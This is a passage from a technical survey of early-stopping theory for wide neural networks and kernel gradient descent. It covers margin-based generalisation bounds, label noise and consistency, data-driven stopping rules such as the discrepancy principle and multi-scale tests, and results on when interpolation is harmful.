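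For γ = 0.25 and t = 10,000, C is about 1,360 and √C is about 37. Ignoring constants, the width C⁴ is about 3 × 10^12, each neuron moves at most 0.0007, and 0.06% of the neurons can switch on a given input. The linear pairs contribute 37/√n to the complexity and the switching pairs contribute 33/√n, for a total of 70/√n, compared with 1,360/√n if all pairs were treated crudely.

When t is of order n, the population risk averaged over the training steps is, with high probability, of order 1/(γ²n) up to logarithmic factors. The required width is of order 1/γ⁸ times a power of ln n, as in the earlier theorem. On noisy XOR data, the new bound is of order d²/n.

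Li and colleagues tested this prediction on noisy XOR data. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 128 neurons for 500 steps of size 0.1, varying n with d = 6 and then d with n = 64. The test error was about 0.15 d²/n in both series. The theoretical constant is far larger, since 1/(γ²n) is 3,600 d²/n when γ = 1/(60d). The evidence for the scaling is also modest, because noisy XOR has only 2^d possible inputs. With d = 6, a random training set of 64 examples contains on average about 63% of the 64 possible inputs.

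Kernel predictors need at least order d² examples to learn this distribution, by a lower bound that Ji and Telgarsky quote from Wei and colleagues. Networks that leave the kernel regime can learn it from fewer. In *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024) proved that stochastic gradient descent with a step size as large as the width learns noisy XOR perfectly in about ln d steps. Their result uses order d examples, up to logarithms, and a network of constant width with a quadratic activation.

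### Stability, smooth activations and depth

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, obtained the 1/(γ²n) rate earlier for smooth activations, using algorithmic stability. The curvature bound for regression depends on the error. With the logistic loss, the slope of the loss replaces the error, and the size of the slope is at most the loss itself. The negative curvature is therefore at most of order L/√M, which shrinks as the training loss L falls.

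Any difference between two runs of gradient descent, one of them without the i-th example, then grows by a factor of at most about e^(A/√M), where A is of the order of the training loss accumulated over time. Since A is of order C = (ln t/γ)², a width M of order C² keeps this factor bounded. Leaving out the example adds at most η/n times its loss to the difference at each step, and these additions total order C/n on average over the examples. The expected generalisation gap is also of order C/n.

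The constants are smaller here than in the ReLU theorem of Ji and Telgarsky. For a tanh network with γ = 0.25, inputs of length at most 1 and initial outputs of size at most 1, the bound on the gap is 4.8 with 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, and 0.096 with a million of each. The second case requires about 40 billion neurons. The guarantee holds on average over training sets, while the ReLU theorems hold with high probability.

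The logarithms come from the exponential tail of the logistic loss. If the loss decayed only as 1/z^β for large z, the reference point would need outputs of order t^(1/β) to reach a loss of 1/t. Taheri and Thrampoulidis show that the bound on the gap would then be of order t^(2/β)/n and the required width of order t^(4/β). With β = 2, the gap bound is of order t/n, the same growth as in regression.

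For deep ReLU networks with J layers, Li and colleagues proved a population risk bound of order J⁶/(γ²n). Earlier bounds multiplied the norms of all the layers, which gives a factor exponential in J. Li and colleagues instead write the change in the output as a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains the change in that layer's weights, and the later layers enter through sparse matrices whose size they can bound. The table omits logarithms, and the entry by Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar is for deep networks with smooth activations.

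| Result | Activation | Width | Population risk | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) | High probability |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Smooth | 1/γ⁴ | 1/(γ²n) | Average |
| Lei and colleagues | ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) | High probability |
| Taheri and colleagues, deep | Smooth | 1/γ^(6J+4) | e^(O(J))/(γ²n) | Average |
| Li and colleagues, deep | ReLU | J¹⁶d/γ⁸ | J⁶/(γ²n) | High probability |

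The first row bounds the probability of misclassification, and the others bound the logistic risk. A wrong prediction has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so the error rate is at most 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 times the logistic risk.

### Separable classes give little reason to stop

Adding the training loss to the gap, and ignoring constants, bounds the population risk at time t by

(ln t/γ)² (1/t + 1/n).

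The table evaluates this for γ = 0.25 and n = 100,000.

| Training time t | Training loss | Gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.008 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

The sum is smallest at about t = 6n, and training a thousand times longer than in the fourth row only doubles it. Shamir proved a bound of this form for linear classifiers in 2021, and Taheri and Thrampoulidis extended it to two-layer networks with a width of order (ln t/γ)⁴. In noisy regression, by contrast, the stability bound t/n is vacuous by t = n. In classification, stopping too early is worse than stopping too late, since a network stopped at t = √n, the usual choice for noisy regression, would have barely begun to separate the classes.

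### Noisy labels and consistency

A positive margin rules out label noise. If two inputs x and x′ have opposite labels, adding their margin conditions shows that γ is at most half the distance between their gradient features. For the ReLU kernel, this bound is 0.13 for inputs 10 degrees apart and 0.04 for inputs 1 degree apart. With noisy labels, oppositely labelled inputs get closer to each other as the training set grows, so its margin tends to zero.

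With noisy labels, the best output is also finite. If an input has label +1 with probability p, the logistic loss is smallest at the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for p = 0.9. When the network separates the training set, its outputs grow far beyond this value and it becomes overconfident.

Ji, Li and Telgarsky proved that gradient descent with early stopping avoids this problem for any distribution with bounded inputs. They train the hidden layer of a ReLU network on the logistic loss. As n grows, the population risk tends to the smallest value any function can attain, so the method is consistent. The predicted probabilities also converge to the true ones, and the misclassification rate to the best possible, because the excess logistic risk is at least twice the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities and at least half the square of the excess misclassification rate. An excess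 risk of 0.005 therefore guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05 in the probabilities and a misclassification rate within 0.1 of the best possible.

The proof again uses a reference point, which is now a fixed model of infinite width that approximates the log-odds and does not depend on the data. Ignoring logarithms and powers of d, the excess risk is at most the sum of

- the reference model's own excess risk
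- a linearisation error, which shrinks as the network widens
- R²/t, where R measures the size of the reference model's weights
- a generalisation term of order (R + B)/√n, where B limits how far the trained weights can travel.

If a user knows R and stops once the weights have moved that far, B is of order R. For a fixed reference model, a stopping time of order √n then makes the last two terms of order 1/√n. If the user doesn't know R, B can grow like √t and the generalisation term like √(t/n), the same rate that the ball argument gives in regression. Both terms still go to zero as n grows if the stopping time is of order n^(1−ξ), with ξ between 0 and 1, which is the schedule the consistency theorem uses.

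For classification, the required width is polynomial in n rather than polylogarithmic. The factor e^τ now multiplies a loss that does not tend to zero, so the linearisation error τ must shrink along with the target accuracy. The theorem sets the width to M = n^(40(1−ξ)/3), which is about 5 × 10^26 neurons for ξ = 1/2 and n = 10,000.

Ji and colleagues checked that suitable reference models exist by training linear classifiers on the frozen initial features of a wide network, using pairs of MNIST digits. They stopped training when the weight norm divided by √n was about 1/2. The test error was about 0.01 for distinguishing 1 from 5 and 0.08 for distinguishing 3 from 5. A complexity term of 1/2 is not vacuous, but it is far larger than either error.

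They did not prove that stopping is necessary. Their only result in that direction is for one-dimensional inputs, where any classifier that fits every noisy label, and does not change sign between neighbouring examples with the same label, has an error rate that stays above the best possible by a constant. They did not prove that trained networks behave like this, and the result does not cover higher dimensions.

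Later work only partly improved the width and the rate under noise. Braun, Kohler, Langer and Walk proved a closely related result soon afterwards, but it requires a condition on the Fourier transform of the label probabilities. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar showed that deep networks with smooth activations approach the optimal loss at the rate 1/√n after √n steps, with a width polynomial in n. The general theorem of Lei and colleagues does not assume separable classes, but it bounds the population risk by a constant multiple of the reference model's risk, plus smaller terms, so it does not show that the excess risk tends to zero when labels are noisy.

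### When the kernel description survives

The margin theorems hold for a training time chosen in advance and a width large enough for that time, so at a fixed width they eventually stop applying. Ignoring constants, a network with 10^8 neurons and γ = 0.25 satisfies the smooth-activation condition (ln t/γ)⁴ ≤ M up to about t = 7 × 10^10, but the ReLU condition (ln t/γ)⁸ ≤ M only up to about t = 12.

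A kernel description can hold at all times only if the optimal outputs are finite. Plenk and colleagues therefore either penalise distance from the initial weights or smooth the labels so that no class has probability zero. They treat the softmax, which converts outputs into probabilities, as part of the loss. If it is part of the network instead, the kernel changes during training even with these remedies.

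They tested both remedies, label smoothing and a penalty, on a four-layer network that classified MNIST digits as odd or even. With ordinary labels, the kernel values at three inputs kept growing throughout training, consistent with a 2025 proof by Yu and colleagues that the kernel can diverge. With label smoothing, the values settled, but far from where they started. A penalty of strength 0.01 kept them almost constant, even at a fairly small width. The theory explains the difference. Without a penalty, the required width grows as the curvature of the loss shrinks, and the logistic loss is nearly flat where predictions are confident.

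## Can the stopping time be chosen from the training data?

The best stopping time for noisy regression depends on the size R and smoothness r of the target, the capacity exponent b and the noise variance σ². Users rarely know these values, and errors in them can change the computed time substantially. Several rules estimate the time from the data instead.

### Holding out some of the data

The usual practice is to stop where the error on m held-out examples is lowest. This requires no kernel, no value of σ² and no assumption about f*. The held-out error also measures the performance of the network itself, including the effect of any departure from the kernel regime.

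The held-out error at time t is

(1/m) Σ (f_t(x_i) − f*(x_i))² − (2/m) Σ ε_i (f_t(x_i) − f*(x_i)) + (1/m) Σ ε_i².

The last sum varies most from sample to sample, but it is the same at every t, so it cancels when the user compares two times. The middle sum has standard deviation 2σD/√m, where D² is the excess risk. This is smaller than D² once m exceeds 4σ²/D², which is 500 examples when σ = 1 and the excess risk is 0.008.

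The main drawback of holding out data to choose the stopping time is that less is left for training. For r = 1/2 and b = 2/3, the best excess risk shrinks like n^(−0.6), so training on half the data raises it by about 52%, and training on nine tenths raises it by about 7%. Cross-validation reduces this loss by rotating the held-out part, but it requires retraining the model for each part, up to n times if each part is a single example.

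The user also has to train past the best time to see the error rise. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2016), in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*, raise the same objection to Lepskii's method, which computes the predictors for many training times and picks the longest time whose predictor still agrees with the earlier ones up to noise. Lepskii's method adapts to an unknown r, usually with an extra logarithmic factor in the rate.

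### A threshold computed from the eigenvalues

Raskutti and colleagues use neither held-out data nor repeated training. Their rule takes the eigenvalues λ_j of the kernel matrix K and stops at the last time t for which

(σ²/n) Σ_j min(λ_j t, 1) ≤ 1/(4e²t),

where e is Euler's number. The left side estimates the variance, and the right side stands for the bias of a target with RKHS norm at most 1. This is the balance that defines the critical radius, except that it uses the eigenvalues of the sample and includes a factor of 4e², about 30.

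With high probability, the mean squared error at the training inputs is at most 4/(et) at every time t up to the stopping time. When the kernel's eigenvalues fall like j^(−1/b), the error at the stopping time is of order n^(−1/(1+b)), which is optimal for targets in the RKHS. The same rate holds for new inputs.

The factor of 30 makes the rule stop much earlier. For the ReLU kernel on the sphere with d = 3, n = 10,000 and σ = 0.5, the rule stops at about t = 97, but would stop at about t = 890 without the factor. *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018) restates the rule without this factor and calls the resulting stopping time "sharp".

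In the earlier example, nine tenths of the target's mean square is in a linear part and one tenth is in a harmonic of degree 4. The excess risk is 0.064 at t = 97 and 0.0007 at the best time, t = 1,700. The target's squared RKHS norm is about 54, well above the assumed limit of 1. The rule cannot correct for this because it uses the labels only to estimate σ².

The stopping rule cannot adapt to r, for the same reason. With n = 10,000, b = 2/3 and all constants set to 1, it stops at t = 250 for every target. If r = 1, this gives an excess risk of 0.004, compared with 0.002 at the best stopping time. If r = 1/4, it gives 0.067, compared with 0.038. These losses are modest, but the ratio of the rule's risk to the best risk grows as a power of n.

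Raskutti and colleagues compared their rule with two others on a piecewise linear function of one variable, which lies in the RKHS of the kernel they used. One of the others held out half the data. The other minimised Stein's unbiased risk estimate,

training error + (2σ²/n) Σ_j F_j − σ²,

where the training error is the mean squared error on the labels and F_j is the spectral filter along the j-th eigenvector. This is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared distance from f* at the training inputs. Over 10,000 trials at each sample size from 10 to 300, the eigenvalue rule had the lowest error of the three once n exceeded 50.

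The comparison favours the eigenvalue rule, because the target satisfied that rule's assumption and hold-out validation left only half the data for training. Raskutti and colleagues say that the other two rules might work better for a target outside the RKHS. They knew of no theoretical guarantee for stopping by Stein's estimate, and the guarantees they cite for hold-out validation give optimal rates only for some function classes.

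### Stopping when the training error reaches the noise level

The discrepancy principle, which comes from the theory of inverse problems, stops training when the mean squared training error, which training produces anyway, falls to σ². A predictor equal to f* would have a training error of about σ², so a lower value suggests the model has begun to fit the noise.

Celisse and Wahl (2020), in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, give a more exact justification. Averaged over the noise, the training error of kernel gradient descent is

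bias + (σ²/n) Σ_j (1 − F_j)².

Let v = (σ²/n) Σ_j F_j, which is an upper bound on the variance. Because F_j lies between 0 and 1, (1 − F_j)² lies between 1 − 2F_j and 1 − F_j. The expected training error minus σ² therefore lies between bias − 2v and bias − v. When the expected training error equals σ², the bias must be between v and 2v, so the expected error at that time is at most three times the smallest value of bias + v over all times. The argument does not involve r or b.

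A user sees the actual training error, not its expected value. For normally distributed noise, the average of the ε_i² has a standard deviation of σ²√(2/n), which is 0.014 for n = 10,000 and σ = 1. With r = 1/2 and b = 2/3, the bias and variance at the best time are each about 0.004, so the chance variation is more than three times as large as the quantity the rule is meant to detect.

If the noise in a particular sample is one standard deviation below average, the training error reaches σ² at about t = 63. If it is one standard deviation above average, training continues until about t = 1,800. The excess risk is 0.017 in the first case and 0.015 in the second, compared with 0.008 at t = 250.

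Celisse and Wahl prove that, with high probability, the squared error at the training inputs exceeds a constant multiple of the best possible one by at most order σ²/√n. A sharper proof could not remove this term, because Blanchard and colleagues had already shown that every stopping rule based on the residuals incurs such an error for truncated singular value decomposition, which fits the kernel directions one at a time. When training stops, a little unfitted signal and an unusually noisy sample can produce the same training error. Hold-out validation and Stein's estimate avoid this problem by comparing different training times on the same noise, but this requires training past the best time.

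The term does not worsen the rate when the best possible rate is slower than n^(−1/2), that is, when r is below b/2. For targets outside the RKHS, Celisse and Wahl show that the discrepancy principle reaches the best known rates for r between (1 − b)/2 and b/2, provided that training also ends at an "emergency stop" of order n/ln n. For b = 2/3, this range is r between 1/6 and 1/3.

For ReLU networks on high-dimensional inputs, the loss in rate is small even inside the RKHS, because the best rate at r = 1/2 is close to n^(−1/2). The loss in rate is larger for smoother targets and smoother activations.

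### Smoothing the residuals

Most of the noise in the training error lies along eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with tiny eigenvalues, which gradient descent takes a long time to fit. Celisse and Wahl reduce its effect by multiplying the residual along each eigenvector by √(λ/(λ + 1/T)) before squaring, where λ is the eigenvalue and T is a smoothing parameter. This factor is close to 1 when λ is well above 1/T and close to 0 when λ is well below it. The smoothing reduces the expected contribution of the noise from σ² to σ²N(T)/n, where N(T) is the effective dimension of the kernel matrix at time T. Training stops when the smoothed training error falls to this level, or at t = T if that comes first.

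Celisse and Wahl choose T by solving T·N(T) = n, which balances bias and variance when r = 1/2. With n = 10,000 and b = 2/3, T is about 250 and N(T) is about 40. If σ = 1, the standard deviation of the smoothed noise is then at most 0.0009, about a sixteenth of its value without smoothing. The resulting rate is optimal for every r from 1/2 to 1 + b/2. The eigenvalue rule of Raskutti and colleagues uses the same balance, but its guaranteed rate stays at n^(−1/(1+b)) however smooth the target is.

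Smoothing also reduces the effect of an error in σ². Suppose the user's estimate of σ² is 5% too low. Without smoothing, training continues until the network has fitted 5% of the noise, which corresponds to about 500 directions and an excess risk of about 0.05. With T = 250, the threshold is too low by 5% of 40 directions, or 0.0002. Nguyen and Mücke report that a consistent estimate of σ² can replace the true value without affecting the guarantees.

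Smoothing also hides signal. If f* has much of its variation along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, the smoothed error reaches its threshold while a lot of signal remains unfitted. Celisse and Wahl ran gradient descent on functions of one variable, with 200 to 1,000 equally spaced inputs and 200 repetitions. For a smooth target, the unsmoothed rule did worst with both kernels they tried, and at n = 800 its stopping times varied much more than those of the smoothed rule. For a piecewise constant target, which lies outside the RKHS, the unsmoothed rule was closer to the best possible stopping time at every sample size. So a user has to know roughly how smooth the target is to choose between the two rules.

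### Testing at several scales

Nguyen and Mücke found that the smoothed rule tends to stop too early when T is either too large or too small. A small T hides signal, and a large T lets in more noise, which can push the error below the threshold by chance. At time t, their 2026 rule therefore tests T = t, et, e²t and so on up to n, where e is Euler's number. Training stops only when the smoothed error is below its threshold for every one of these values.

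For n = 10,000 and t = 100, the grid is 100, 272, 739, 2,009 and 5,460. With r = 1/2, b = 2/3 and σ = 1 as before, the unfitted signal at t = 100 is about 0.01. Most of it is visible at T = 272, where the standard deviation of the smoothed noise is about 0.0009, so that test fails clearly and training continues. Without smoothing, the standard deviation would be 0.014, which is larger than the signal. The user does not have to guess which T is informative, because one failed test is enough to continue training.

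The version for neural networks also chooses the width, before any network is trained:

1. Take the next width m from the list e, e², e³ and so on, rounded down, up to n.
2. Draw m random neurons and compute the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix of the untrained network.
3. Run kernel gradient descent with this matrix until it passes the tests at all scales, or until t = m.
4. Accept the width if the tests were passed before t = m and if m is at least c′(ln n)⁸ · n/N, where N is the effective dimension at the stopping time and c′ is a constant. Otherwise, return to the first step.
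5. Train a network of the accepted width for the accepted time.

The third step uses the kernel predictor because it takes less computation to evaluate than a trained network, and the condition in the fourth step is meant to keep the two predictors close. In principle, the tests could use the network's own residuals instead. The thresholds are cσ² max(effective dimension, ln ln n)/n, where c is another constant.

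Nguyen and Mücke prove that a two-layer network chosen and trained in this way has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a squared error of at most

C n^(−2r/(2r+b)) log⁴(1/δ).

This is the optimal rate, and the algorithm does not need r or b as input. The result requires a smooth activation, known σ², light-tailed noise, f* in the RKHS, and an effective dimension bounded above and below by constant multiples of t^b. The table compares the ranges of r over which the four rules, all of which need σ², have an optimal guarantee.

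| Rule | Needs eigenvalues | Optimal for | With b = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raskutti and colleagues | Yes | r = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Discrepancy principle | No | (1 − b)/2 < r ≤ b/2 | 1/6 to 1/3 |
| Celisse and Wahl, smoothed | Yes | 1/2 ≤ r ≤ 1 + b/2 | 1/2 to 4/3 |
| Nguyen and Mücke | Yes | r ≥ 1/2 | 1/2 and above |

None of the rules covers targets with r between 1/3 and 1/2 in this example.

The theorem does not make the choice of stopping time fully automatic, because the constants c and c′ may depend on r, b and the noise. Nguyen and Mücke conjecture that setting both to 1 would also work in the random-feature version of the algorithm, which trains only a linear model on top of random neurons. In the network version, c′ = 1 is not usable at ordinary sample sizes. With n = 10,000 and N = 40, the ratio n/N is 250, which agrees with the width that the kernel comparison needs for r = 1/2. But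 (ln n)⁸ is about 52 million, so the condition requires about 13 billion neurons, and the largest width on the list is 8,103. For r = 1/2 and b = 2/3, the condition with c′ = 1 could first hold at around 10^39 examples. A practical version needs a much smaller constant, which the theorem does not give.

The simulations test the random-feature algorithm, whose width condition contains ln n in place of (ln n)⁸. Nguyen and Mücke set the constants so that the logarithm cancels, which leaves m ≥ n/N. They generated 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points with three normally distributed inputs, a linear target and σ = 1, and repeated the experiment 200 times. They also used a public dataset on the compressive strength of concrete, which has eight inputs and a strongly nonlinear target. On both datasets, the single-scale rule of Celisse and Wahl tended to stop too early, while the multi-scale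 rule varied less between repetitions and had a lower test error. The algorithm typically stopped at a width of about d√n, which is 95 for the synthetic data, and greater widths brought little improvement.

These experiments used Gaussian-kernel predictors and trained no networks. They support using several scales, at least over the single-scale rule, but they do not test whether a trained network of the chosen width stays close enough to its kernel for the chosen time to suit it. They also leave out hold-out validation, which most users would otherwise choose. The new algorithm was much faster than the single-scale rule because its random features reduce the computation from order n³ to order nM² ln n operations for a width of M. The multi-scale tests add little computation once the eigenvalues are known.

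### Minimising an upper bound on the risk

Another rule is to stop training where a bound on the population risk is lowest, which is possible when the bound depends only on the data. Martin Xavier, Chamoin and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step Early Stopping Strategy using Neural Tangent Kernel Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, do this for a single step of gradient descent on a two-layer network with fixed output weights.

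Let A be the length of the initial error vector along the top eigenvector of the kernel matrix. A step that removes a fraction β of this component lowers the mean squared training error by (2β − β²)A²/n. The complexity term in the bound rises in proportion to the step, by 2γβA²/n, where γ can be computed from the initial errors, the kernel matrix and a limit on the size of the prediction errors. The bound therefore falls by

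(2A²/n) β(1 − γ − β/2),

which is largest at β = 1 − γ. In narrow networks a second step would usually raise the bound, so training ends there.

They tested the rule on a network with 10 tanh neurons that learns to imitate a controller for an oscillator from 800 examples. Almost all of the initial error lay along the top eigenvector, which suits the method, and γ was 0.18. The single step reduced the test loss from 0.39 to 0.10. Training about three times as long would have reduced it to 0.054. The bound at the stopping time was 0.31 even without its confidence term, about six times the lowest test loss.

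Hoang and colleagues extend the idea to all of training, using the sum of the mean absolute training error and a complexity term 2C‖a‖/√n, where a is the vector of weights and C² is the mean squared length of an input. For a linear model, the eigenvalues determine how both terms change with time, so one can find when the sum stops falling without having to run gradient descent.

To apply the rule to images, they pre-trained a network with four hidden layers of 10 neurons each on pairs of MNIST digits, froze the hidden layers, and retrained the output weights from zero on 10,000 images. The table gives times in gradient steps.

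| Digits | Rule stops | Bound lowest | Test loss lowest | Lowest test loss | Test loss without stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 342 | 357 | 356 | 0.1166 | 0.1172 |
| 0 and 1 | 415 | 415 | 418 | 0.0582 | 0.0590 |

The agreement in time is striking but has little practical effect, because stopping early improves the test loss by only 0.5% for the first pair and 1.4% for the second. The eigenvalues explain why the gain is so small. For 3 and 5, the two largest are about 12,900 and 11,400, and the third is 48. By step 342, gradient descent has fitted about 98% of the labels' component along each of the top two eigenvectors and under 2% along the third, so the test loss hardly changes over a long stretch of training. If the pre-training used the same images, as the description suggests, the features also depend on the labels, and the bound does not strictly apply to them.

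Hoang and colleagues report that their rule fails when there are more features than examples, because the bound then starts to rise almost at once. A short calculation shows when the bound falls at first. Let g be the length of the vector (1/n) Σ y_i h_i, where h_i is the feature vector of example i. For labels of ±1 and weights that start at zero, the training error first falls at the rate g² and the complexity term rises at the rate 2Cg/√n, so the bound falls only if g exceeds 2C/√n. For random labels g is typically C/√n, so the rule correctly stops before any training. In the paper's example with two Gaussian classes, the condition holds for up to about 4n/3 features, which is consistent with the reported failures. A wide network has far more features than examples, but g can still be large if the target lies mostly along the top eigenvectors.

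### Does the lowest point of a loose bound match that of the risk?

A bound far above the risk can still reach its minimum at the same training time as the risk, because the location of the minimum depends only on the bound's slope. But the slope is usually wrong too, because the complexity term penalises the distance the weights move to fit the signal as heavily as the distance they move to fit the noise.

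The target with a linear part and a degree-4 part shows the effect. For the gradient features of a wide ReLU network with d = 3, n = 10,000 and σ = 0.5, and with prediction errors treated as normally distributed, the absolute-error bound is lowest at about t = 350. Its value there is 0.48 without the confidence term, and the true mean absolute error is 0.41, so the bound is quite tight. But the excess risk in squared error is 0.02 at t = 350, about thirty times the 0.0007 at t = 1,700. The bound is lowest this early because the weights would have to travel about 1.5 times as far as they have by t = 350 to fit the rest of the degree-4 part, and this would raise the complexity term by more than it would reduce the training error.

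Validation on 1,000 held-out examples would easily distinguish these two times, because their squared errors differ by about 0.02 and label noise gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 0.0045.

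## Does training past the stopping time always do harm?

For r = 1/2, b = 2/3 and n = 10,000, the stability bound on the excess risk is about 1 at t = 10,000, while the kernel calculation gives 0.047. Both are upper bounds, so neither proves that the network is worse at t = 10,000 than at t = 250. An upper bound can rise with t even when the risk does not, if the proof becomes less precise. Showing that long training does harm requires a lower bound on the risk or an exact formula for it.

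Harm is easy to show at the training inputs, where a network that fits every label differs from the true function by the full label noise. At new inputs, the harm depends on how far the effect of each fitted error ε_i extends beyond x_i. Fitting the noise spoils predictions everywhere if the effect reaches the neighbouring training inputs, but the network can fit every label and still predict well if the effect stays within a tiny region around x_i.

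### An exact risk curve

The variance of a kernel predictor never falls during training, at either new inputs or training inputs, so the risk rises once the variance grows faster than the bias falls.

The usual proofs minimise a sum of upper bounds on the two. As Li, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay*, point out, this does not guarantee that the risk itself follows the same curve. They computed the risk exactly for a large class of kernel methods. For gradient flow, the excess risk divided by

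Σ_j e^(−2λ_j t) f_j² + (σ²/n) Σ_j (1 − e^(−λ_j t))²

tends to 1 as n grows, where f_j is the coefficient of f* along the eigenfunction e_j. This holds for training times that grow with n, up to any power of n below n^(1/b).

The excess risk therefore does follow a U-shape for these kernels. With b = 2/3 and n = 10,000, the range extends towards t = 10⁶, far past t = n. Ignoring constants, the excess risk grows from 0.008 at the best time to 0.22 at t = 100,000 and about 1 at t = 10⁶, when the network has fitted the noise.

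The theorem assumes a fixed input dimension, eigenvalues bounded above and below by a power law, and eigenfunctions that do not concentrate too strongly on a few inputs. Kernels that depend only on x·x′ meet the eigenfunction condition if the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The signal in f* must also have a power-law tail, which excludes polynomials.

### Straight lines between noisy points

For inputs on a line, we can see what a fully trained network does between the training points. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks with biases and all weights trained. The kernel's eigenvalues fall like j^(−2), so b = 1/2. If f* lies in the RKHS, stopping at a time of order n^(2/3) gives an excess risk of order n^(−2/3), the best possible rate.

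With n equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1, a wide enough network differs from the straight lines joining neighbouring data points by at most order √(ln n)/n² once the training time t exceeds a multiple of n² ln n. For n = 10,000, the best stopping time is of order 460, and the network gets this close to the straight lines by a time of order 10⁹.

At a fraction u of the way from one input to the next, the noise in the straight-line fit is (1 − u)ε_i + uε_(i+1), which has variance σ²((1 − u)² + u²). Averaged over u, this is 2σ²/3. With σ = 0.5, the excess risk is therefore about 0.17 at every large n, while the excess risk with early stopping tends to zero as n grows. More data does not reduce the excess risk of the straight-line fit, because it moves the inputs closer together without making any label less noisy.

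### Interpolation in a fixed dimension

Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, extended the negative result to other dimensions. Their proof relies on the variance of ridge regression never falling as the penalty shrinks, so the variance at any positive penalty is a lower bound on the variance at interpolation. They computed this bound at penalties just above n^(−1/b), where it is of order σ²n^(−ε) for an arbitrarily small exponent ε. It follows that for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs uniform on a sphere, the excess risk after unlimited training is at least of order σ²n^(−ε) if n and the width are large enough.

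This is slightly weaker than inconsistency, as they note. The sample size from which the bound holds depends on ε, so an excess risk that shrank like 1/ln n would satisfy the theorem and still tend to zero. Li, Gan and colleagues sharpened the lower bound to order σ²/(ln n)⁴ for every training time of order n^(1/b) or more. Ignoring constants, this is only 0.00014 for n = 10,000 and σ = 1, below the 0.008 that early stopping achieves. With b = 2/3, it exceeds the best rate, n^(−0.6), only when n is above about 500 million. Both results still rule out any useful rate of convergence.

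*Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) uses a different measure of error, which multiplies the squared error along eigenfunction e_j by λ_j^(−q). Setting q = 0 gives the usual mean squared error, and q = 1 gives the squared RKHS norm. The paper proves that, for the kernels Li, Zhang and Lin consider, the error of interpolation does not tend to zero for any q above 0. Fitted noise lies mostly along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which this measure weights more heavily.

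Rakhlin and Zhai proved inconsistency in the usual sense in 2019 for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions. Buchholz extended the result in 2022 to all dimensions for a range of kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space, a space of functions with a given number of square-integrable derivatives.

*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) shows that narrowing the kernel as n grows does not fix the harm from fitting noise. A narrower kernel reduces the error from noise because each noisy label affects a smaller region, but it also learns the signal only in small regions around the training inputs. No choice of bandwidth makes both the error from noise and the error in learning the signal vanish.

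On some input distributions, interpolation does harm whatever the model. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári cite a 2019 result by Köhler and Krzyżak for networks whose training error is far below 1/n. For every large n, there is a distribution with σ² = 1/4 on which the excess risk of such networks stays above a fixed constant. The distribution puts positive probability on individual inputs, so a new input can coincide with a training input. An interpolating predictor then returns the noisy training label, even if it confines each error to its own input.

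### Harm without label noise

Late training can also do harm when the labels are exact. In *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*, Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021) studied the linearised ReLU network without biases, with only the hidden layer trained. They analysed the solution that fits every label with the smallest possible weights, which gradient descent on this model converges to.

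For a class of learnable functions nearly the same as that of Arora and colleagues, the error decreases towards a limit as the network widens. Without noise, this limit tends to zero as n grows. For targets outside the class, the error provably stays above a positive constant however large n and the width are.

In a simulation with 50 inputs on a circle, the fully trained model predicted well when the target was made of sine and cosine waves of frequencies 0, 1, 2 and 4. When the frequencies were 3, 5, 7 and 9, it had a higher error than a model that always outputs zero, so not training at all would have been better. The kernel without biases lacks these odd frequencies, so the network's outputs at x and −x are the same apart from a linear part. The second target takes opposite values at x and −x, so fitting it at x pushes the prediction at −x towards the wrong sign, and the target acts like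 label noise.

Their result for learnable functions does not contradict the inconsistency theorems, because its bound on the effect of noise is too loose to be informative. The bound contains a noise term that grows as a power of n. In the simulation this term comes to about 1,200, even though the noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.014 per label.

### Many input dimensions

*The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) reports that adding a narrow spike to a broad kernel can make interpolation harmless even in a fixed dimension, because the broad part fits the signal and the spike fits the noise. In high dimension, ordinary kernels already have this shape.

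Consider a kernel κ(u), where u = x·x′/d and the inputs have length √d. For two independent random inputs, u is about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 for d = 1,000, so κ(u) is close to κ(0) + κ′(0)u. For an input paired with itself, u is 1 and the kernel is κ(1). When n is proportional to d, the kernel matrix (here without the factor 1/n) is therefore nearly the sum of

- a constant
- κ′(0) times the matrix of the values u
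- κ(1) − κ(0) − κ′(0) times the identity matrix.

The identity part connects each training input only to itself. It can fit a random label without affecting the prediction at a new input.

According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), interpolation in high dimension can reach the best possible convergence rate, but only in some settings. Suppose the sample size n grows like d^a, where d is the input dimension. If a is not a whole number, interpolation reaches this rate for targets up to a certain smoothness, but not for smoother ones. If a is a whole number, interpolation is inconsistent.

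### When interpolation beats stopping

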